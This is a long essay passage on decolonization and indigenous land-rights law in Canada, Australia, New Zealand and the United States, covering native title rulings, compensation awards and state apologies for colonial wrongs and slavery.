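Colonized people pressed hardest for decolonization, which sets it apart from the campaign against the slave trade. Critics in Europe helped, particularly during the wars in Kenya and Algeria, and after 1945 each new state could speak and vote at the UN. The Second World War had weakened the colonial powers, their colonies had become more expensive to govern, and the United States was strong enough to punish an ally. Anti-colonial fighters could also get weapons and refuge from countries that were already independent.

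Decolonization cost the ruling countries less than they had feared. The Dutch had expected ruin without Indonesia, but their economy grew quickly in the 1950s, and Indonesia had to take over a large part of the colony's debt. Settlers often lost much more. About 800,000 left Algeria in 1962, most with little of what they had owned, and around half a million people later fled to Portugal from its colonies. Much of the sacrifice therefore fell on people who had opposed decolonization. The heaviest losses were the deaths of colonized people during the struggle, which were partly caused by their rulers' delay.

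Decolonization came in time to prevent a great deal of harm, because hundreds of millions of people were alive to govern themselves and most still had their languages and land. The economist Amartya Sen observed that India has had no major famine since independence, whereas the Bengal famine of 1943 killed perhaps three million people. He credited elections and a free press, which make it politically dangerous for governments to let people starve. But independence did not end violence, and departing powers sometimes made it worse by leaving too hastily or resisting independence too long. Angola went straight into a civil war that killed several hundred thousand people. Portugal abandoned East Timor in 1975, and Indonesia invaded within weeks of the territory's declaration of independence. The occupation caused at least 100,000 deaths before the Timorese voted for independence in 1999.

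## Land-rights rulings for indigenous peoples

Decolonization gave no state to peoples who had become minorities inside the countries that took their land, so many of them turned to those countries' courts. Since the 1970s judges, mainly in Canada and Australia, have recognised native title (called Aboriginal title in Canada), meaning rights in land that arise from a people's own law and occupation before colonization. British governments had accepted versions of this principle in 1763 and 1840, and a parliamentary committee endorsed it in 1837, when indigenous peoples still held most of the land in question.

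### Rights acknowledged in time and not enforced

In 1763 Britain took over France's territory in Canada, and native nations around the Great Lakes attacked the British garrisons there. That October King George III issued a Royal Proclamation on governing the new lands. Hickling's *The Cowichan Decision Explained* recounts that the king reserved the land west of the colonies "for the use of the Indians" and condemned the "great Frauds and Abuses" of earlier purchases. He forbade his subjects to settle there unless the Crown (the state acting in his name) had first bought the land by agreement. Frontier wars were expensive, so respecting native rights also saved Britain money.

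Colonists crossed the line anyway, and Britain never kept enough soldiers in the west to remove them. George Washington, who was buying western land, wrote in 1767 that he saw the Proclamation as a "temporary expedient to quiet the Minds of the Indians". In 1783 Britain ceded the country south of the Great Lakes to the United States in a treaty that did not mention the peoples living there. The Crown went on buying land by treaty across much of Canada, but it made almost no treaties in British Columbia.

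In 1835 the House of Commons appointed a Select Committee on Aborigines to examine how British settlers treated indigenous peoples. Its chairman, Thomas Fowell Buxton, had succeeded Wilberforce as leader of the anti-slavery cause in Parliament. The committee reported in 1837 that the native inhabitants of any land had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil", and that in Australia settlers had taken the land with no title except superior force. It advised London to keep control of dealings with indigenous peoples, because colonial legislatures represented the settlers who wanted the land.

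The government followed little of this advice. In 1838 it appointed protectors of Aborigines in what is now Victoria, but gave them no power to keep sheep farmers out, and it closed the scheme in 1849. Disease, hunger and killings reduced the Aboriginal population there from probably more than 10,000 in the mid-1830s to about 1,900 in 1853. In the 1850s Britain gave most of the Australian colonies self-government and control over land, the opposite of what the committee had recommended.

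Buxton's committee reported only four years after Parliament voted to abolish slavery, when the abolitionists were at the height of their influence, so Britain did not lack conviction. But protecting Aboriginal land would have meant policing British settlers across a continent, which was harder than sending a naval squadron to stop some foreign slave ships, and no large group of British voters demanded it.

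The Treaty of Waitangi is the clearest example of how much the recognition of indigenous peoples depended on their strength. In 1840 New Zealand had about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans. More than 500 Māori chiefs signed the treaty, nearly all of them in a Māori text. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and the Crown guaranteed them possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, they granted the Crown *kāwanatanga* (governance) and kept *tino rangatiratanga* (full chieftainship) over their lands.

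In 1847 Justice Henry Chapman ruled in New Zealand that the Crown could not end native title in peacetime without the owners' consent. By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori. War followed in the 1860s, and the government confiscated more than a million hectares. From 1865 a new Native Land Court turned collective ownership into individual shares, which were much easier for settlers to buy. In 1877 Chief Justice James Prendergast called the Treaty of Waitangi "a simple nullity". Māori owned nearly all of New Zealand's land in 1840 and now own about 5 per cent.

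### How claimants prove native title and how states end it

The United States Supreme Court set out an influential early doctrine in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). One side claimed land that investors had bought from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples in the 1770s, while William M'Intosh had bought his from the federal government. No tribe took part in the case. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for M'Intosh. Under his "discovery" rule, the first European nation to reach a territory gained the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants, and the United States had inherited that right from Britain. The tribes could stay on their land but could sell it only to the government, which could also take it by conquest.

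Marshall did not claim that this was just, writing that "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". His ruling recognised an indigenous right but made it cheap to end, since a people with only one possible buyer cannot bargain for a fair price. In 1832 he ruled that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. The state and the federal government drove the Cherokee out anyway, and around 4,000 people died.

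Modern native title began with a case that the Nisga'a of British Columbia lost. They had never signed a treaty, and they asked Canadian courts to declare that nobody had lawfully ended their title. In *Calder* (1973), six of the seven Supreme Court judges agreed that the Nisga'a had held title before the British came. Those six split evenly on whether colonial land laws had ended it, and the seventh voted to dismiss the case because the Nisga'a lacked permission to sue the province. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau had refused to recognise such claims, but within months of the ruling his government offered to negotiate. The Nisga'a treaty took effect in 2000 and covers about 2,000 square kilometres.

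Australian courts had treated the continent as if nobody had owned it before the British arrived. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, challenged that doctrine. Queensland's parliament tried to end the case by cancelling the islanders' rights without compensation, but the High Court struck down the law because it breached the federal Racial Discrimination Act. In *Mabo No 2* (1992), decided five months after Mabo's death, the court recognised the Meriam people's title by six votes to one.

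The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025) explains the reasoning. When the Crown acquires new territory, courts presume that it did not mean to disturb existing property. Native title comes from the indigenous people's own laws, and the courts enforce it. But the Crown also gained the power to end private rights in land, and a valid grant extinguishes native title to the extent that the two conflict. Justice Gerard Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, would not cast doubt on "titles acquired under the accepted land law". The court could therefore recognize native title only on terms that kept those titles secure.

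Australian claimants must now get through four steps:

1. They identify a society that had its own laws about the land when Britain claimed sovereignty.
2. They prove that each generation since then has gone on observing those laws without a substantial break.
3. They prove that the laws still connect them to the land they claim.
4. The court then examines the history of each piece of land. A freehold grant, which gives full private ownership, ends native title permanently, even if the state later gets the land back. A lease for grazing may leave some rights, such as hunting and ceremony.

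In Canada, an indigenous people claiming title to land must show that it alone occupied the land when Britain asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia means 1846. The Supreme Court set this test in *Delgamuukw* (1997), in which the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed about 58,000 square kilometres of the province. The Court ordered a new trial because the first judge had given almost no weight to their oral histories, but the new trial never took place.

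Indigenous title is also harder to extinguish in Canada. The Supreme Court requires a "clear and plain" intention to end title, and it held in *Delgamuukw* that provinces have no power to end it. Since 1982 the constitution has protected any title that survived. Governments may still override that title for an important public purpose, but they must consult the people who hold it and justify the interference in court.

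In *Tsilhqot'in* (2014) the Supreme Court of Canada declared Aboriginal title for the first time, over about 1,750 square kilometres. The dispute began with a logging licence in 1983, and the trial took 339 days. The court held that title could cover a whole territory, including land where people regularly hunted and fished, and rejected the province's argument that a semi-nomadic people could hold title only to particular spots it had used intensively. Mondaq's *BC Court Of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title To Entire Claim Area* reports that in April 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal applied this approach to the Nuchatlaht and recognised their title to about 210 square kilometres of Nootka Island. The trial judge had granted them title to only a narrow coastal strip. The Nuchatlaht had deliberately left private property out of their claim.

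### How earlier loss defeats a claim

Australia's requirement of unbroken custom is hardest on the peoples whom settlers disrupted most. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies along the Murray River in the south-east, lodged a claim in 1994. The trial judge, Howard Olney, relied heavily on the memoirs of a nineteenth-century sheep farmer. In an 1881 petition, Aboriginal people on the Murray had asked for land to farm because settlers had taken their own, and Olney read this as evidence that they had already given up their traditional way of life. He concluded that the "tide of history", a phrase from *Mabo No 2*, had washed away any real observance of their laws.

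The High Court upheld his decision in 2002 by five votes to two. In a later case, the Federal Court said that claimants could not excuse a break in custom by showing that white settlement had caused it. A people is therefore less likely to succeed if the state took its land early and moved its children to missions than if settlers did not want its land. In *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century*, Sean Brennan (2026) describes the period that began about a decade after *Mabo* as one of "judicial retrenchment".

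Courts still decide cases by this rule. On 30 July 2026 the Federal Court rejected a claim by the Gunditjmara to a stretch of coast around Warrnambool, in Victoria. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area* (2026) reports that they had not proved that they had continuously observed their laws in relation to that area. The neighbouring Eastern Maar people opposed the claim, and the judge found their evidence of their own connection persuasive. The Gunditjmara already held native title further west.

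In the remote north, where settlers took less land, governments often agree to recognize native title. The Western Yalanji people obtained native title over 170,827 hectares of Cape York by agreement in August 2026 (Torre, 2026, *Western Yalanji determination brings Cape York native title 'to the finish line'*). Native title now covers more than a third of Australia, but claimants share rights to much of that land with other users, and most of it is far from the cities.

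American courts have accepted delay as a defence against tribal land claims. Federal law in the 1790s required the national government's consent to any purchase of tribal land, but New York kept buying Oneida land without it. The Oneida had a reservation of about 300,000 acres in 1788 but held only 32 acres by 1920. In the late 1990s they bought back some land in the city of Sherrill, inside the old reservation, and refused to pay property tax on it, arguing that it was tribal territory again.

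The Supreme Court ruled against the Oneida in *City of Sherrill* (2005) by eight votes to one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that two centuries had passed, that the area was now overwhelmingly non-Indian, and that the tribe had waited too long to revive its sovereignty. But the Oneida had protested for generations, and federal courts had refused to hear their claim for compensation until 1974. Three months after *Sherrill*, an appeals court used the same reasoning to cancel an award of about $248 million to the neighbouring Cayuga, who had lost their land in similar purchases.

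From 1927 to 1951, it was a crime in Canada to raise money for an indigenous land claim without the government's permission. A court that treats a long delay in suing as consent therefore needs to consider whether the claimants were able to sue. Otherwise, it can reward a state for having kept its victims out of court.

### What the payments amounted to

In the Fort Laramie treaty of 1868 the United States guaranteed the Sioux a reservation that included the Black Hills of South Dakota. Prospectors found gold there in 1874. Congress stopped the Sioux's food rations until they gave up the hills, and in 1877 it took more than seven million acres. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to consent to giving up land, but only about a tenth had signed.

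In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux by eight votes to one. The judges used the land's estimated value in 1877, $17.1 million, and added simple interest of 5 per cent a year:

- 5 per cent of $17.1 million is $855,000 a year.
- Over 103 years, this comes to about $88 million.
- With the original $17.1 million, the total is about $105 million.

Simple interest excludes what each year's interest could have earned. At 5 per cent compounded yearly, the same sum would have grown to about $2.6 billion.

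The Sioux refused the money because accepting it would have ended their claim to the land, and they have never considered the Black Hills to be for sale. The fund has since grown to well over $1 billion in government accounts, while some Sioux reservations remain among the poorest places in the country. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land in the hills, which would not have required evicting any private owners, but Congress did not pass his bill.

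Australia's method of calculating compensation for lost native title dates from the High Court's 2019 decision in the Timber Creek case. The Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples sought compensation for the Northern Territory's land grants and public works on 127 hectares in a small town. The court assessed their economic loss from the market value of the land, and their cultural loss separately, for the damage to their spiritual connection with it.

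| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Economic loss, at half the land's freehold value | A$320,250 |
| Simple interest | A$910,100 |
| Cultural loss | A$1,300,000 |
| Total | A$2,530,350 |

The judges valued the claimants' rights at half the freehold value because those rights did not let them exclude other people from the land. Lower courts had used 80 and then 65 per cent.

Two awards in 2026 applied this method to large mines. Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra people near Borroloola in the Northern Territory won A$54 million for cultural loss from the McArthur River zinc and lead mine, and almost A$745,000 for economic loss (NITV's *Traditional Owners to receive millions from Northern Territory government in Australia* (2026)). Their lawyers had asked for A$225 million.

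In Western Australia, the Yindjibarndi people claimed A$1.8 billion in compensation for iron-ore mines that Fortescue had run on their land since 2012 without an agreement. They argued that economic loss should reflect what a reasonable miner would have paid for their consent. Justice Stephen Burley rejected this and based it on land values, which are very low in the desert. Mondaq's *Yindjibarndi And WA Government To Appeal* reports awards of A$136,757 for economic loss, A$217,152 in compound interest and A$150 million for cultural loss. Both the Yindjibarndi and the state have appealed.

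The law values the land as bare ground even when others have grown rich from the ore beneath it. Cultural loss has no market price, so judges decide what the community would consider fair. In the McArthur River case, Justice Katrina Banks-Smith described her figure in almost those terms. Such awards let a court recognise a harm that a land valuer would miss, but the amount depends on what the society that caused the harm considers fair.

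New Zealand compensates Māori through negotiated settlements. Its parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, and ten years later allowed it to examine claims going back to 1840. The Tribunal can usually only recommend a remedy. In 1987 the Court of Appeal made the claims harder to ignore by stopping the government from transferring public land to state companies without protecting Māori claims.

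The Ngāi Tahu people of the South Island sold 34.5 million acres to the Crown between 1844 and 1864 for £14,750, but the Crown failed to provide the reserves, schools and hospitals they expected. In 1998 they settled for NZ$170 million, an apology and the right to buy certain Crown properties. Estimates of their loss start at about NZ$12 billion, so the cash covered at most 1.4 per cent of the loss. The government compared claims by the amount of land lost, the seriousness of the Crown's conduct and the size of the group, and never promised to pay in proportion to the loss. In 1994 it had also proposed a limit of NZ$1 billion on all settlements combined.

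| Case | Measure of the loss | Payment | Payment as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Nation, 1980 | $2.6 billion, the 1877 value with compound interest | $105 million, refused | 4 per cent |
| Ngāi Tahu, 1998 | at least NZ$12 billion | NZ$170 million | at most 1.4 per cent |
| McArthur River, 2026 | A$225 million claimed | about A$55 million | 24 per cent |
| Yindjibarndi, 2026 | A$1.8 billion claimed | about A$150 million | 8 per cent |

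The two Australian estimates of loss are the amounts the claimants' lawyers asked for, which may exceed the actual loss, so the four shares are not strictly comparable. Even a small payment can matter if a people controls it. Ngāi Tahu invested its payment in property, fishing and tourism and now owns assets worth well over NZ$1.5 billion.

### Yunupingu and Cowichan

The Gove Peninsula in northern Australia has produced two landmark cases half a century apart. In the first, in 1971, the Yolngu people lost a case against a bauxite mine because the judge held that Australian law did not recognise native title. LSJ's *Native title older and deeper than the constitution* recounts that the defeat led to an inquiry and then to the Land Rights Act of 1976, under which the federal government began returning land in the Northern Territory. Aboriginal people now own about half of the territory under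 this law.

The Yolngu leader Galarrwuy Yunupingu later sought compensation for mining leases and other acts by which the federal government had cut back his clan's native title between 1939 and 1969. Many lawyers believed that only acts after 1975, when the Racial Discrimination Act took effect, could give rise to compensation (Parliament of Australia's *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*). Australia's constitution requires the federal parliament to provide "just terms" when it acquires property. The government made two arguments against applying that rule at Gove:

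- The High Court had held in 1969 that the rule did not apply to laws for federal territories. That case came from New Guinea, then under Australian rule, where a landowner had challenged the government's claim to the minerals under his people's land.
- Native title was always liable to extinguishment, so ending it did not take anything that the holders had securely owned.

In March 2025 the High Court unanimously rejected both arguments. Four judges wrote jointly that if the common law recognised rights under Yolngu law only conditionally, it would treat native title as inferior to those rights and destroy the equality before the law that was the point of *Mabo*. The Australian Government Solicitor, whose lawyers acted for the losing side, notes that a valid law can end any right, but that this does not make rights conditional from the start.

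The ruling settles questions of law, but the Yolngu must still prove their title and the amount owed. Yunupingu died in 2023. The just-terms rule binds only the federal government, but the colonies and states took most of Australia's land. For most Aboriginal peoples, title extinguished before 1975 therefore remains uncompensated.

The Cowichan case in British Columbia concerns a broken promise. The Cowichan, who live mainly on Vancouver Island, had a summer village on the Fraser River, in what is now Richmond. In the 1850s, colonial officials promised to reserve such settlements. Hickling, who supports the ruling, describes how Richard Moody, the official responsible for reserving the land, used an agent to buy part of the village site for himself. Other officials bought neighbouring plots. The Cowichan petitioned for their land rights in 1909.

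The trial ran for 513 days, and in August 2025 Justice Barbara Young declared that the Cowichan held title to about 300 hectares, less than half of what they had claimed. Some of it was private property, over which no Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title before (OKT Law's *The historic Cowichan decision* (2025)). She held that the province had never had the power to extinguish the title by selling the land. The governments argued that the Cowichan had sued too late, but she replied that the Crown could not break its duties and then rely on the passage of time. This is close to the opposite of the reasoning in *Sherrill*.

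The remedy was more limited than the principle. Mandell Pinder's law-firm summary, *Cowichan Tribes v Canada (Attorney General), 2025 BCSC 1490*, reports that Young declared Canada's and Richmond's titles to many plots invalid but suspended that declaration for eighteen months. She ordered Canada and British Columbia to negotiate. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private titles. Two other First Nations, the Musqueam and the Tsawwassen, had opposed the claim, and the Musqueam said the Cowichan had fished there with their hosts' permission.

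Private owners have still suffered from the uncertainty. In *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners’ property titles*, John Carpay, who campaigns against the ruling, writes that no sales were recorded in the area in the fifteen months after it. Other causes may have contributed, but a buyer would have good reason to wait. The area's largest private landowner, Montrose Properties, asked to reopen the trial. Young refused in June 2026 because the company had known of the claim since at least 2016 and had waited for the result before trying to join.

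In December 2025 New Brunswick's Court of Appeal took the opposite view in a case brought by the Wolastoqey Nation. It held that courts could not declare Aboriginal title over private land, because doing so "would sound the death knell of reconciliation" with other Canadians. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal on 28 May 2026. CityNews' headline, *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026), presents this as a ruling on the question, but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent. All the parties to the Cowichan case are appealing (The Canadian Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026)). Carpay expects the main hearing in November 2027.

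### Resistance from parliaments and voters

Legislatures have often cut back what indigenous peoples won in court. In 1996 the Australian High Court held that grazing leases, which cover about 40 per cent of the country, did not necessarily end native title. The deputy prime minister, Tim Fischer, promised farmers "bucketloads of extinguishment", and parliament narrowed the law in 1998. In 2003 New Zealand's Court of Appeal allowed Māori to seek customary ownership of the foreshore and seabed. The following year parliament vested that land in the Crown. A later government replaced the law in 2011, but the new law limited Māori rights more strictly than ordinary ownership would have.

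On 14 October 2023 Australians voted on whether to add an indigenous advisory body, known as the Voice, to the constitution. Parliament could have ignored its advice, and the change would not have transferred any land. About 60 per cent of voters rejected it, with a majority against it in every state. Some opponents were indigenous, including Senator Lidia Thorpe, who wanted a treaty instead. The result is therefore an imperfect measure of how much Australians cared about indigenous people, but it does show that most voters opposed even a body that could only give advice.

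By contrast, New Zealand's parliament defeated the Treaty Principles Bill in April 2025, by 112 votes to 11. David Seymour, leader of the small ACT party, had proposed it in 2024 as part of a coalition agreement. It would have replaced the principles that judges had drawn from the Treaty of Waitangi with definitions written by parliament, and limited special Māori rights mainly to those agreed in Treaty settlements. Tens of thousands of people marched to parliament in protest, and about nine in ten of roughly 300,000 written public submissions opposed the bill. Māori make up almost a fifth of New Zealand's population and have reserved seats in parliament, so they had political allies and votes that Aboriginal Australians, at under 4 per cent of Australia's population, lacked.

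British Columbia has moved the other way. In 2019 its legislature unanimously passed an act to align provincial law with the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. On 24 October 2026 the Conservatives won an election after promising to repeal it. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Next premier pledges to work with First Nations* (2026) links part of their support to fears about private property after the Cowichan ruling. In November the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, ordered his attorney general to repeal the act and prepare a law defending private titles (Rebel News' *Doerkson orders DRIPA repeal in new attorney general's mandate*).

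The political commitment behind the unanimous 2019 vote lasted seven years. By 3 December the attorney general, Caroline Elliott, had asked the Supreme Court of Canada to delay a case about the act because repeal would make the case pointless (Joveski, 2026, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*). Grand Chief Stewart Phillip warned that repeal would bring more uncertainty and legal battles (Joveski, 2026, *UBCIC Grand Chief warns of legal battles*). Repeal would not reverse the Cowichan ruling, since Aboriginal title rests on the constitution, which a province cannot change alone.

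### What judges did that governments would not

Indigenous people pressed for these rulings themselves, often over several generations. They could not threaten rebellion, and in Canada, Australia and the United States they had few votes. Their main leverage was the law of the states that had dispossessed them. Calder's case pushed Canada to negotiate, and in British Columbia unresolved land title now gives miners and loggers a reason to seek Indigenous consent. Judges helped create that leverage by ruling for people who had little power to compel them.

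This makes native title better evidence of moral conviction than most of decolonization. The judges in *Mabo* and *Yunupingu* reasoned much as Singer says members of a group must. If the law protects one person's inherited land, a court needs a disinterested reason to refuse to protect another's. Courts have to give reasons even when the party bringing the claim is weak. Judges with secure posts also do not need to win the next election, whereas governments had to satisfy the voters who lived on the land.

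Courts also limited indigenous claims. *Mabo* left private owners secure, and *Sherrill* protected settled expectations against a treaty claim. In the Gove case of 1971, the judge rejected a claim that politicians later met through legislation. In 1970 Congress returned 48,000 acres around Blue Lake, a sacred site in New Mexico, to the people of Taos Pueblo without a court order. Governments could therefore act on conviction, and they did so most easily where the land was remote or already publicly owned.

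The stronger party paid little compared with what it had taken. New Zealand's settlements have cost less than NZ$3 billion over three decades, about 2 per cent of what its government now spends in a year. Judges bore none of the expense of their decisions. The largest private burden may fall on landowners in Richmond, who took no part in the original fraud. This is partly why Hickling and Carpay, who disagree about the ruling, both want the Crown to carry the burden of putting things right.

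For many peoples, legal recognition came after most of the harm. Indigenous Australians spoke more than 250 languages in 1788. Children now learn only about a dozen as their first language, and native title cannot restore the others. Where land was still intact, recognition could prevent further loss. The Tsilhqot'in, for example, gained control over forests that the province had licensed for logging. Yindjibarndi witnesses told the court that the Fortescue mine had destroyed caves and water places and crushed their ancestors' remains. Justice Burley found that their spiritual relationship with that country had changed permanently, even if the company one day closes the mine and lets them return.

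## State apologies for colonial wrongs and slavery

Courts can award land or money, but many victims also want the state to admit that it wronged them. In a state apology, a representative of the state acknowledges a wrong and expresses remorse on the state's behalf. A prime minister can apologize without giving anything up, so an apology is strong evidence of conviction only when the state also pays, changes its policy or takes a political risk.

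### Counting apologies

Marieke Zoodsma and Juliette Schaafsma of Tilburg University in the Netherlands built a database to test the common claim that the world is in an "age of apology". They started from two existing collections, at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada and Columbia University in New York. From 2017 to the end of 2019 they searched news archives, library catalogues and the web in English, Arabic, Mandarin, French and Spanish.

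They counted statements that states or their representatives made to groups of people, at home or abroad, about human rights violations. A statement qualified if the speaker apologised, said sorry or asked for forgiveness. An expression of regret, remorse, guilt or shame qualified only if the speaker also acknowledged wrongdoing or responsibility, or recognised the victims' suffering.

*Examining the 'age of apology'* (Zoodsma and Schaafsma, 2022) reports 329 apologies by 74 countries. The number rose after the Cold War, and faster in the last twenty years. Established liberal democracies and countries moving towards liberal democracy were the most inclined to apologise. On average, more than a generation passed between the violation and the apology. Portugal's president, Mário Soares, apologised in 1995 for the persecution of Jews during the Inquisition, which had begun some five centuries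 earlier.

The count has grown since the search ended. Tilburg University's *Strong increase in the number of state apologies for human rights violations* (2021) reports more than 350 apologies, and *Vizualizing Apologies for Human Rights Violations*, an undated web page that charts the database, reports 376, with a peak in 2018. A search in five languages probably missed some apologies, and older ones leave fewer traces online, so the real rise may be less steep than the recorded one.

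These are counts of statements, so a state that apologises repeatedly for one war adds to the total each time. Nearly half of the original 329 concern violations in wartime, and Tilburg University notes that apologies for slavery are rare. The web page breaks down the totals for the three states that have apologised most often:

| Country | All apologies | War, excluding civil war | Colonial rule or settler colonialism | Slavery |
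|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60 | 45 | 13 | 0 |
| Germany | 30 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 11 | 1 | 4 |

About a fifth of these 117 apologies (23) are for colonialism or slavery. Japan made 13 of the 23, all concerning Korea, and Germany made five, all concerning its killing of Herero and Nama people in Namibia.

Japan and Germany lost the Second World War and then needed good relations with countries they had invaded. The United States was on the winning side and has never apologised for dropping atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This contrast favours the power-shift explanation, at least for apologies about war.

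The link with liberal democracy is harder to interpret. Citizens of democracies may care more about past victims, but victims there can also vote, sue and speak to the press. A new president who apologises for a dictatorship that has just ended discredits his opponents and risks little. In Univers' interview *The impact of political apologies*, Zoodsma attributes the timing to the end of the Cold War, which left governments room to look at their pasts.

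### What governments say

Zoodsma, Schaafsma and colleagues, in *These Are Not Just Words*, analysed the texts of 203 apologies by 50 countries. They checked each for nine elements:

- an explicit apology or expression of regret;
- an acknowledgement of wrongdoing;
- an acceptance of responsibility;
- a recognition of the victims' suffering;
- a promise not to repeat the wrong;
- a promise of reparations;
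- a statement that the victims belong to the community;
- praise for the victims;
- a recognition of moral values or norms.

Most apologies included an explicit apology, an acknowledgement of wrongdoing and a recognition of suffering, but only some of the other elements. Their content varied with how contentious the apology was at home and whether the recipients lived in the apologising country, but was only weakly associated with cultural differences.

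About 60 per cent of the texts refer explicitly to at least part of what the state did. Many of the others describe it with vague words such as "events" or "tragedy", or leave out who was responsible. When the Dutch foreign minister, Ben Bot, expressed regret in 2005 for his country's 1947 offensive against Indonesian nationalists, he called it a "large-scale deployment of military forces". In 2020 King Philippe of Belgium wrote to the president of the Democratic Republic of Congo that in the Congo Free State, the personal colony of King Leopold II, "acts of violence and atrocities were committed", without saying who committed them.

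### Who supports an apology

*Global perceptions of state apologies for human rights violations* (2024) reports a survey of 11,023 people in 33 countries. Respondents considered state apologies reasonably important but were less keen for their own country to apologise. This gap was wider in countries with strong norms of honour and in those whose people saw themselves more as victims than as perpetrators.

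The project's report to the European Union, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, describes an experiment that was probably part of the same survey, although the report puts the number of countries at 32. Respondents imagined that their country had either committed violence or suffered it, then judged different versions of an apology. In her doctoral thesis, *Make Every Word Count*, Zoodsma concludes that people in very different countries care most about whether the state acknowledges the harm.

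Singer argued that people who accept a principle for others feel pressure to apply it to themselves. The survey suggests that this pressure is real but limited, since people endorsed the principle of apologising more readily than they applied it to themselves.

In *The Impact of Political Apologies on Public Opinion*, Kitagawa and Chu (2021) examined what leaders gain or lose by apologising. In large survey experiments in Japan and the United States, they gave respondents short descriptions of grievances from the Second World War and randomly varied the kind of apology the government made, so differences in approval could be attributed to the apology.

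Both acknowledging wrongdoing and expressing remorse raised approval of the apologising government among people in the recipient country. In the apologising country, a backlash was likely among nationalists, conservatives, people who favour hierarchy between groups, and people who did not see the recipient as an important strategic partner. Apologising to a useful ally is therefore politically safer than apologising to a people who can offer nothing in return, which is the opposite of what concern for the weak would predict. However, the grievances studied were between two powerful states, and voters may respond differently to an apology for slavery or one made to an indigenous minority.

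### Eight apologies and their delays

During the Second World War, the United States forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, into camps. In 1893, American and European residents overthrew Hawaii's queen with the support of United States marines. Australian officials took Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families for much of the twentieth century to assimilate them. A national inquiry in 1997 estimated that officials removed between one in ten and one in three indigenous children from 1910 to 1970. Canada sent about 150,000 indigenous children to boarding schools, mostly run by churches, where staff punished them for speaking their own languages and abused many of them.

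The Netherlands kept people enslaved in Suriname and its Caribbean islands until 1863. From 1966 to 1970, Danish doctors fitted contraceptive coils in about 4,500 Greenlandic women and girls, roughly half of those of childbearing age. Many had not consented, and some were as young as twelve.

| Apology | When the harm ended | Date of apology | Direct victims alive? | Money or legal liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
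| United States, Japanese American internment | 1946 | 1988 | Yes, about 82,000 | $20,000 each; accepting it ended legal claims |
| United States, overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom | Never reversed; overthrown in 1893 | 1993 | No | None |
| Australia, removal of children | About 1970 | 2008 | Yes, thousands | None with the apology; federal payments for some from 2022 |
| Canada, residential schools | Late 1990s | 2008 | Yes, about 80,000 | Yes, under a 2006 legal settlement |
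| United States Senate, slavery and segregation | 1865 and the 1960s | 2009 | Of segregation, yes | None; disclaimer |
| United States Congress, wrongs to Native peoples | No single date | 2009 | Of later wrongs, yes | None; disclaimer |
| Netherlands, slavery | 1863 | 2022 and 2023 | No | €200 million fund, nothing to individuals |
| Denmark, coils in Greenland | Mostly the 1970s, 1991 at the latest | 2025 | Yes | 300,000 kroner each, agreed after the apology |

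After abolishing slavery in Suriname in 1863, the Dutch made most freed people work under contract for ten more years, so many Surinamese date real freedom to 1873. The Dutch apology for slavery may not have been the first by a European country, because Columbia University's *Political Apologies* lists one by Denmark to Ghana in November 2017. The Danish foreign minister made that apology during a visit, whereas the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, apologized on behalf of his whole government.

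All the individual payments in the table went to direct victims, and none to people who claimed only as descendants. A government may reasonably think it owes most to the people it harmed directly, and it may also want to limit the bill. In 2009 the Senate offered no money to Americans who had lived under legal segregation, though millions of them were still alive. Paying them the $20,000 that each interned Japanese American received would have cost $20 billion per million claimants.

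### Keeping apologies out of court

A court could in principle treat an apology as an admission of fault, so governments have looked for ways to apologise that don't make it easier to sue them.

In the Civil Liberties Act of 1988, the United States Congress apologised to Japanese Americans and offered each surviving internee $20,000. Anyone who accepted the money gave up all other claims against the government over internment.

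In June 2009 the US Senate apologised for slavery and racial segregation in a resolution which said that nothing in it "authorizes or supports any claim against the United States". The House of Representatives had passed an apology without such a clause in 2008. Some black members of the House objected to the Senate's wording, and the House never adopted the resolution, so the two chambers have never passed the same apology for slavery.

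That December, Congress put an apology to Native peoples into a defence spending act, with a similar disclaimer. The text refers to violence, maltreatment and neglect by "citizens of the United States", which shifts much of the blame from the government to private people. President Barack Obama signed the act but held no public ceremony for the apology.

These disclaimers only prevented claimants from using the apology to support a claim, and did not cancel existing claims. The legal risk was already small, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1995 that descendants of enslaved people could not sue the government for slavery. Their main effect was therefore political, as they let legislators assure voters who opposed reparations that the apology would cost them nothing.

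In its 1993 apology to Native Hawaiians, Congress said it did not intend the resolution to settle any claims. It also acknowledged that the United States had received 1.8 million acres of Hawaiian land without the Native Hawaiian people's consent and without compensating them. In 2008 Hawaii's highest court relied on the apology to stop the state from selling such land until it had resolved Native Hawaiian claims. The United States Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in 2009, holding that the apology had not changed the state's right to sell. The apology gave Native Hawaiians no legal remedy, even though it lacked the kind of disclaimer used in 2009 apologies.

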